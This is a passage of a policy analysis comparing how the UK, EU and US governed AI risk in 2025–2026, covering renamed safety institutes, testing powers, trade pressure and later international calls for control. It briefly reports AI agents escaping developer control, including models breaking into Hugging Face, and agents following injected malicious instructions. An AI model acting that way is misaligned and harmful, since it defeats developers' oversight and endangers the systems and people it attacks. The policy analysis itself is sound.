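General laws still applied in all three jurisdictions. A British bank that uses AI to reject loan applications must obey data protection and equality law, whoever built the model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing only each country's best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. It also records legal force separately from detail, because a company can ignore even thorough voluntary guidance without penalty.

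### Counting the word "safety"

The word "safety" appears more than a dozen times in the UK government's plan, often as part of AISI's original name. In the three pillars of the US plan, which AGORA reproduces, it appears once, in "safety-critical". This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Clifford had thought much harder about dangerous AI than the White House had.

The White House went into more detail on weapons and unpredictable models. Besides naming dangers for CAISI and researchers to study, it described particular attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data. It wanted AI used in safety-critical work to detect changes in its own performance and warn of such attacks. It also proposed security standards for military and intelligence data centres to keep out "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

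Clifford's section on regulation mentions "the most significant risks presented by AI" but does not list them. He had less need to, since he was writing an economic plan and mainly wanted AISI to continue its work, which already included testing for many of them. But a minister who read only his plan would not learn which dangers rules for frontier AI should cover.

The European Commission wrote little about frontier risks because legislators had already dealt with them in the AI Act. But it could have said more about safety at the planned gigafactories. It wanted them to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters and help Europe advance towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across many tasks. It asked these sites to consider energy, water and recycling, but not how to keep such a system under control. The Act would cover a model like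 this once its developer offered it in the EU, so the omission reflects the Commission's priorities more than a gap in the law.

### Rights, misuse and loss of control

"Safety" also covers very different risks. Recruitment software can violate people's rights by rejecting qualified applicants from one ethnic group. A terrorist can misuse a chatbot to work on a weapon. An AI agent can escape its developer's control and pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. A government may take one of these seriously and neglect another.

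| Risk | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to rights and fairness | Leaves it to existing law; AISI dropped bias a month after the plan | Keeps it in the AI Act, with the main rules postponed | Drops diversity and misinformation from federal guidance; keeps some work on deepfakes |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Keeps it, through AISI | Keeps it, as a legal duty | Keeps it, with the most detailed proposals |
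| Loss of human control | Keeps it in AISI's research; the plan's section on regulation does not name it | The plan omits it, but the law covers it | Keeps it as research; leaves it out of CAISI's tests of American models |

The three governments differ most on rights and fairness. Clifford asked ministers to consider marginalised groups but left their protection to existing regulators. The White House was mainly concerned with political bias, but it also addressed some harm to individuals. Trump had already signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the White House worried that fake evidence could also deny people justice in court. It wanted the Justice Department to help agencies that hold hearings adopt a standard for suspect recordings, and NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline. These measures would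 help judges spot fakes without requiring AI developers to prevent them.

All three governments kept working on AI misuse, probably because this work conflicts least with growth. A software company loses almost nothing when its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, whereas testing its recruitment software for bias takes time and money. Security services also want to know what an enemy could do with a model, so the work has supporters inside each government.

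The plans treat **loss of control** least consistently. The White House proposed research on control, but it asked CAISI to look for "malicious behavior" only in the models of America's adversaries, and not to test whether an American model might evade its own developer. By autumn 2026, American developers were responsible for some of the most alarming cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In July 2025, five months after the word "safety" was removed from its name, Britain's AISI started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

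### The two new names of 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration three days earlier. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

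Kyle also gave an economic reason for the change, calling it a "logical next step" that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025). In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) argued that understanding the technology would keep people safe and make them the first to benefit from the wealth it creates.

The government added that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that AISI would no longer focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle replied that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

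Hogarth was right about much of AISI's testing but wrong about its original purpose. The government launched AISI in 2023 with the stated aim of exploring risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. So ministers did narrow its remit, even if few of its testers had to change their work. People worried about unfair software lost a possible ally in government, but the change made little difference to those worried about weapons.

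On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation, a task unrelated to finding out whether a model is dangerous. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

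Early observers interpreted this differently. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger AI rules and so had little reason to flatter the administration. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported more attention to the potential of commercial AI and continued work on safety. In June 2025 MacKenzie had the better evidence, since CAISI kept its place in NIST and its testing role, but what happened to it in 2026 fits Carvao's account better.

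On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the term "Artificial Intelligence" replaced with "Super Intelligence". Apparently as a result, CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What the testing bodies can do

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with testing |
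| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team with an acting director | More than 125 in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists |
| Legal basis | None of its own; ministers promised one in January 2025 | None of its own; a House committee has advanced a bill | The AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | On demand, backed by fines |
| Published work | Tests of individual models and a report on trends | Tests of Chinese models; draft guidance | Guidelines for developers |

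*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. But the White House gave CAISI a part in 17 of the US plan's recommended actions, from testing frontier models to helping write standards for secure data centres. Split evenly, the budget provides less than $600,000 a year for each action.

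AISI depends on developers' cooperation. A company gives AISI's staff access to a model, often before release, and they try to get dangerous help from it or break through its safeguards. They tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to fix and when to release the model. Clifford wrote that AISI was the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The American institute had signed access agreements with both companies that August.

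Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic also signed an agreement with the British government on the day AISI was renamed. In a press release from DSIT (2025), Kyle's department, the company said it would keep working with AISI to "research and evaluate AI capabilities".

In December 2025 AISI published its findings from two years of tests. Its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. Getting one model to help with biological weapons took about 40 times as much expert effort as it had for another model released six months earlier. This is useful evidence that safeguards can improve, and a company would have struggled to provide it credibly about its own models. But companies had released systems whose safeguards AISI could break, and AISI had no power to stop them.

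**CAISI** works in much the same way but publishes less. Its best-known report, from September 2025, found that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents tested to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. In 2026 CAISI contributed to the assessments, cited by Prabhakar and colleagues, that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American models. Both subjects fit the US plan's emphasis on competition with China.

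CAISI's leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

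In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, one of the US plan's authors, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

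Critics fear that officials so close to the president might soften their findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that this closeness could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. With more money, CAISI could run more tests, but nobody outside government could check its conclusions unless it published them. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the results and set national standards.

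CAISI still publishes some work. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 30 out of another 100 complete it using the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. Good guidance could make different companies' tests easier to compare, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

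On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill becomes law, a president could not abolish CAISI without Congress. Even OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

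The AI Office has far stronger powers than AISI and CAISI, which depend on developers' goodwill. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can first require a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface and ask for the source code. It can fine developers that refuse.

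But the AI Office has the shortest record as a tester. It sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026. In the EU plan's section on regulation, the Commission gave the office one new project, the help desk for companies, and did not mention testing. The €9 million was to pay for outside specialists on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among other risks. Hiring them is a sensible way to start quickly, but the office still needs enough experts of its own to judge their work and to argue with a developer's engineers.

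### Objections and replies

Britain kept most of its safety testing but never created the duties it had promised. A critic could dispute the claim about testing, because a developer could refuse AISI access before releasing its most dangerous model, when testing matters most. Ministers reply that Britain could lose access to advanced models if it passed a law, but that leaves AISI with no recourse if a company withdraws.

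The EU set aside the least, because all three kinds of risk remained in its law. But the postponed high-risk rules protect nobody until December 2027, and a duty on frontier developers means little if the AI Office cannot check their claims. The Commission had already argued in its 2025 plan that the Act's success would depend on "how workable its rules are in practice". That argument can justify waiting for technical standards, but not leaving the AI Office short of testers, because the rules can work only if developers trust that the office understands their models.

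The White House kept research on weapons and control while opposing most binding duties. CAISI's small budget, lack of a director and unpublished reports are the best evidence that the White House values even this research less than its plan suggests. It did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, and pointed instead to its new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

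The administration also defends voluntary action on principle. When it announced its accord with AI companies on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". An accord can take effect much faster than a law, which is valuable when models change every few months. But by early November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises, so the public would have to trust them to do so.

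### A ranking for each question

These rankings run from most to least protective. Britain comes second on duties in force because its data protection law covers the whole country, while Americans' protection depends more on where they live. Britain comes first on changes to duties only because ministers promised a new law on the day the plan came out. Their later retreat from that promise counts under the last question. Testing has separate rankings for powers and experience because the body with the strongest powers has the least experience.

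| Question | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specifically does the plan name harms? | US | EU | UK |
| Which binding duties were in force? | EU | UK | US |
| Does it add, keep or remove duties? | UK | EU | US |
| Can the testing body compel access? | EU | UK and US, level | – |
| How much testing has that body done and published? | UK | US | EU |
| What did the government do afterwards? | EU | UK | US |

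## Whether the plans show a coordinated retreat

The claim that the UK, the EU and the US made a coordinated retreat from risk-focused governance combines two claims, that they weakened their risk rules and that they agreed to act or knowingly acted together. Either can be true without the other, since governments can weaken their rules at the same time without coordinating, and can also work together to make rules stricter.

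The Trump administration cancelled a reporting duty that was in force and then fought state laws that imposed similar ones. Britain dropped a promise to legislate, and the EU postponed rules that had not yet started. None of the three gave up work on weapons or cyberattacks. "Retreat" is therefore a fair word for what happened to American federal rules and to protection against unfair software, but not for the EU's duties on frontier developers, which started on time.

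Coordination is harder to judge because governments often negotiate in private. But the main explanations of the plans lead us to expect different public evidence.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Some observers of the Paris summit in February 2025 thought that Europeans were aligning themselves with the US. Bortoletto wrote this about the EU, and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI wrote it about the UK. Alignment doesn't require agreement, since one government can copy another without consulting it. If both sides wanted the alignment and discussed it, however, it would amount to a joint retreat.

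Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman suggest in their history of British policy that ministers may instead have been motivated by a fear of losing investment. Mario Draghi gave the EU a similar reason to hurry when he warned that it was falling behind the United States. On this view, the governments responded separately to the same competition.

Peter Kyle described a shift to national security when he renamed AISI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute regretted the end of AISI's work on bias. They disagreed more about whether the change was good than about what it was.

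The last explanation applies only to the EU. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the Digital Omnibus on AI through the European Parliament, described it as giving companies more time while keeping the AI Act's structure. If so, the EU would be simplifying the Act without retreating from it.

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| Joint retreat | Talks about risk rules before the changes; unusual wording that appears in several governments' texts; one government's concession in return for another's |
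| Separate responses to competition | Decisions with different starting dates and domestic causes; frequent appeals to investment and rivals; continuing quarrels among the three |
| Shift to national security | Less work on bias and misinformation, with as much or more on weapons and cyberattacks |
| Simplification without retreat | Later deadlines and less paperwork, while the main duties survive and officials enforce them |

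These explanations can overlap. Competition may explain why governments acted, and the shift to security describes which protections they were willing to give up. Only a joint retreat would require the governments to have been in contact with each other.

The starting dates suggest that the plans were separate responses. Kyle commissioned the UK plan in July 2024 and Draghi published his report that September. Both happened while Joe Biden was still president and American developers still had to report on their most powerful models. The British and European turn towards growth therefore began before the American retreat, though this doesn't rule out coordination on later steps.

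### How rules can weaken without an agreement

An example from game theory shows how governments could end up with weaker rules without discussing them. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose two governments compete for AI investment worth four points. If both keep their rules or both loosen them, each gets two points. If only one loosens its rules, it gets all four. Each government that keeps its rules also gives both countries one point of safety, because a dangerous model can do harm across borders.

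| | B keeps its rules | B loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A loosens its rules** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its rules, A gets 4 points by keeping its own and 5 by loosening them. If B loosens its rules, A gets 1 point by keeping its own and 2 by loosening them. So whatever B does, A does better by loosening its rules, and the same is true of B. They end up with 2 points each, when keeping their rules would have given them 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments can reach the worse result without any agreement, though avoiding it would probably require one.

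The outcome depends on how easily investment moves. In the table, a government that loosens its rules gains two points of investment and loses one of safety. If loosening attracted only half a point of investment, each government would do better to keep its rules, whatever the other did. The same would be true if a government's own rules brought it three points of safety instead of one.

Some rules drive investment away more easily than others. A company can avoid slow British planning decisions, or British copyright law on training, by building its data centre in another country. But moving doesn't avoid the AI Act, which covers what the company sells in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Competition for investment therefore explains the race to speed up building permits better than it explains the EU's delay to its high-risk rules. The missing technical standards and the complaints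 of European firms are at least as important in explaining that delay.

The table fits Britain's position at the end of 2026 rather well. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued that a frontier law might deprive Britain of access to the best models and that no country could pass one alone. A minister who believes this expects a British law to drive away a lot of investment and add little safety, since most training happens elsewhere. He will prefer an international agreement and will not legislate first.

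Competition between countries explains the United States' plan less well. The White House did not seem to think that most duties on developers made AI much safer. A government with that view would loosen its rules even if it had no competitors.

### Shared wording and the British deals

The plans share much of their vocabulary. All three promote regulatory sandboxes, and officials in all three places complained of slow adoption and slow permits. But much of this language is older than the plans. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and the Commission included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The word "pro-innovation" appeared in the title of Britain's 2023 white paper on AI and in the Bletchley Declaration, which was about risk. Similar wording is weak evidence of coordination when everyone could have taken it from the same public documents.

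JD Vance openly asked other countries to adopt the American approach when he spoke in Paris. His request shows that the US government wanted them to follow, but not whether any of them agreed to.

The best evidence of coordination by Britain is a *Guardian* report of February 2025, which cited Labour sources as saying that ministers had delayed their promised AI bill as they sought to align themselves with the Trump administration. If this is right, Britain knowingly adjusted its risk policy to fit American policy. That would be closer to coordination than anything in the three plans, though Britain could have followed the US without any agreement between them. The sources were anonymous, and ministers continued to say for months that they would legislate.

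On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, he and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The two governments said they would promote "pro-innovation" AI policies, the nearest they came to a joint statement in favour of lighter rules. But the memorandum had no legal force and did not commit Britain to abandoning a frontier law. It also promised more cooperation on safety testing, with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, working together to understand the most advanced models.

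Investment may have influenced ministers more than the text did. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the visit, including £22 billion from Microsoft. This gave the government a strong reason not to surprise the investors with new duties, whether or not it had promised Trump anything.

In December 2025, within three months of the deal, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended it because of wider trade disputes. American negotiators were unhappy with British food standards and with the digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large online companies. This looks like hard bargaining between governments with different interests. Britain had no AI-specific safety duties to trade away, so the only concession it could have made on frontier rules was to continue without any, which would be very hard to detect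 from outside.

Britain also had a technology partnership with the EU. In 2024, under the previous government, it joined EuroHPC, which runs the EU's public supercomputers. British researchers can compete for some of EuroHPC's research funding, and in October 2025 EuroHPC selected Britain as one of the places for an AI factory antenna. This is the kind of coordination Matt Clifford wanted when he wrote about sharing compute with allies. But it concerns access to computers, not how strictly anyone regulates AI. Britain's participation did not require it to adopt the AI Act or the EU to weaken the Act.

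### American pressure on EU rules

The EU had much more to concede than Britain, because it had binding rules that American companies disliked. The Trump administration had been raising those rules in tariff talks since early 2025.

Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 cannot have caused the Commission to give up on the AI Liability Directive, although earlier American pressure might have contributed to the decision. The Commission adopted the work programme containing that decision on the same day, but a programme covering every area of EU policy takes much longer than a day to prepare.

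On 21 August 2025 the two sides published a joint statement on trade. The United States would limit its tariffs on most European goods to 15%. In return the EU made several promises, a few of which concerned technology:

- The two sides would address "unjustified digital trade barriers".
- The EU would not introduce network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay telephone companies for carrying their traffic.
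- The EU intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres.

The statement did not mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws had not been part of the deal. The word "unjustified" is vague enough for both sides to claim success, because an American official could apply it to the AI Act and a European one could say the Act was justified.

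The $40 billion chip figure was mostly a forecast of what companies would buy. It was worth about €34 billion at the time, more than the EU later hoped to raise for all its gigafactories, including the buildings. The figure put the EU in an odd position because four months earlier the Commission had warned against excessive dependence on foreign technology.

The Americans were still unsatisfied after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, which suggests that it was not part of a secret bargain. Five days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, came to Brussels and told EU ministers that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this "blackmail". In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The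 US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States.

The Omnibus also does not look much like a concession to Washington. Most of the largest developers of general-purpose models are American, so delaying the duties for those models would have been the obvious way to please Trump. The EU left those duties almost unchanged and gave the AI Office direct supervision of systems such as xAI's Grok. It postponed the high-risk rules, which bind many European manufacturers, banks and employers as well as American software companies. This suggests that European businesses influenced the result more than the White House did.

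American pressure may still have had an effect. Laura Caroli's suggestion that the Commission held back its proposals as a bargaining chip is consistent with these events, and a commissioner who expects a trade war may well hesitate to open an investigation. But restraint caused by fear of retaliation would not show that the EU and the US had a common policy.

### What the US plan asked of allies

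The US plan treats other countries as potential customers and as possible weak points in America's defences against China. It does not propose weakening risk rules jointly with the UK or the EU, though it has a general aim of promoting lighter rules abroad.

That aim appears in a passage on international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7 and the G20. According to AGORA's copy, the White House complained that too many of these bodies' efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" that carried cultural agendas at odds with American values. It told the State and Commerce departments to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

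The plan did not name a specific code. But the G7 had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, with the support of Britain, the EU and the Biden administration. If the White House meant that one, it was attacking a text that Britain and the EU had helped to write. Either way, the White House expected to have to argue with other countries, which would be strange if they had already agreed to retreat.

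The plan calls much more forcefully for **export controls**, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States and its allies already restricted exports of the main chipmaking machines, and the White House wanted to add many of those machines' components. It feared that allies' companies would "backfill" by selling China what American companies no longer could.

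If Washington bans American firms from selling a component to Chinese chip factories but the Dutch government lets a Dutch firm sell a similar one, the American firms lose customers and China gets the component anyway. The White House wanted to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, and proposed two penalties if they refused. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the Dutch firm could break American law without exporting anything from America. "Secondary tariffs" would punish a country for its dealings with a third country.

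Here the White House did want coordination, but on stricter rules. It asked for the same in biosecurity, where it hoped allies would eventually adopt its checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The threat of tariffs against friendly governments also makes it less likely that the UK, the EU and the US were quietly following a shared plan.

US and EU aims also conflicted on technology exports. The White House wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country that would join "America's AI alliance". It argued that allies would otherwise depend on Chinese technology. The Commission wanted Europe to depend less on all foreign suppliers, including American ones. The more American packages European hospitals and ministries buy, the smaller the market for the European cloud companies that the EU is trying to build up.

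Including standards in the package could make this worse. A system that meets American standards may not have the documentation or human oversight that the AI Act will require of high-risk products. The exporter then has to adapt it for Europe, which gives it a commercial reason to lobby for weaker European rules. Britain, by contrast, accepted a great deal of American investment, while Clifford's idea of a national stake in frontier AI remained mostly an ambition.

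Separate responses to competition explain the evidence from 2025 better than a coordinated retreat does. The three governments wanted some of the same companies and data centres, followed one another's decisions, and often quarrelled. The main uncertainty is about Britain, whose ministers had good reasons to please Washington and would not have needed to put any promise in writing.

### Whether the turn lasted

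By the autumn of 2026, governments were again discussing the risks of frontier AI at international meetings, as they had at Bletchley. Incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face had made the dangers harder to dismiss as speculation.

On 21 September, Ursula von der Leyen and leaders and ministers from 20 countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among those who signed. Britain, France and the United States were not on the list as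 first published, though it remained open to new signatories.

Von der Leyen had spent much of the previous year promising less red tape, so her signature on the September appeal is informative. She could support both the appeal and the Omnibus because they concern different rules. The Omnibus mainly helps companies that make or use high-risk products, whereas the appeal is about a handful of frontier developers.

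Trump took the opposite position at the UN General Assembly the next day. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the US would not accept, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". In the same debate, Emmanuel Macron wanted each region to have its own AI industry and the capacity to audit the models it used.

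Yet three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced an agreement on AI with China, the rival it had cited to justify much of its plan. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the talks in *Urgent* (2026) as a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

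A channel of this kind could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. The channel would not make the escape less likely. The Trump administration was willing to coordinate on emergencies between states, but left prevention largely to the companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord that Trump reached with American AI executives that September as focused mainly on self-regulation.

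Britain looked elsewhere for partners, renewing its AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October. Under the partnership, the two countries' testing institutes would share information on frontier risks and explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### The Paris Call

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November, mostly by video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), differs sharply from the one Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris in February 2025. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers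 promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration's commitment to outside evaluation is weaker than it first appears. One passage commits signatories to independent evaluation and "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A later passage says developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practice. A company can cite this second passage to resist a test it dislikes. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was toothless.

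Sources differ on who signed. Stanciuc lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list is probably more reliable, since the Netherlands signed. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms only that Andy Burnham joined the meeting and offered AISI's expertise. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

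If Britain did sign, it took a different position from Washington on a text about AI safety. Signing would also make its explanation for refusing the first Paris declaration more believable, because the new text is more specific about governance and security, the two subjects on which ministers had found the old one lacking. But much had changed in between, including the prime minister, so a signature in 2026 would not prove why Britain refused in 2025.

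Neither the Paris Call nor the September appeal mentions discrimination or misinformation. Governments had returned to the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley, in more detail than before, but the protections that had lost ground in 2025 were still missing from the international agenda. This supports the idea of a shift to national security, though "security" now clearly includes AI systems that escape their developers' control.

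### Calls for a global framework

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Airlines and aviation authorities similarly investigate accidents and close calls to prevent the same fault from causing another crash.

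The next day the UN secretary-general told the Security Council that the framework should be based on common minimum requirements for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He cannot impose either, and the United States had rejected global control of AI two months earlier.

Growth was also still part of the discussion. The Barbados summit called for more investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that governments, companies and charities would fund together. A country with hardly any computing power can seek a larger share of the technology and a say in its safety as parts of the same demand.

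Burnham's proposal was the most concrete. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presents this as a principle all nations should support. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four elements as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. AISI is to draft standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

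The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This gave Burnham a strong reason to hurry, but the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

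In the payoff table, this is the move of a government that would like everyone to keep strict rules but does not want to be the only one doing so. The other players have to agree, however, and the G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or reduce it to general principles. Trump might accept the part about reporting incidents, since he has already agreed to something similar with China. He would find independent safety checks harder to accept, because his administration has so far asked American developers only for voluntary cooperation.
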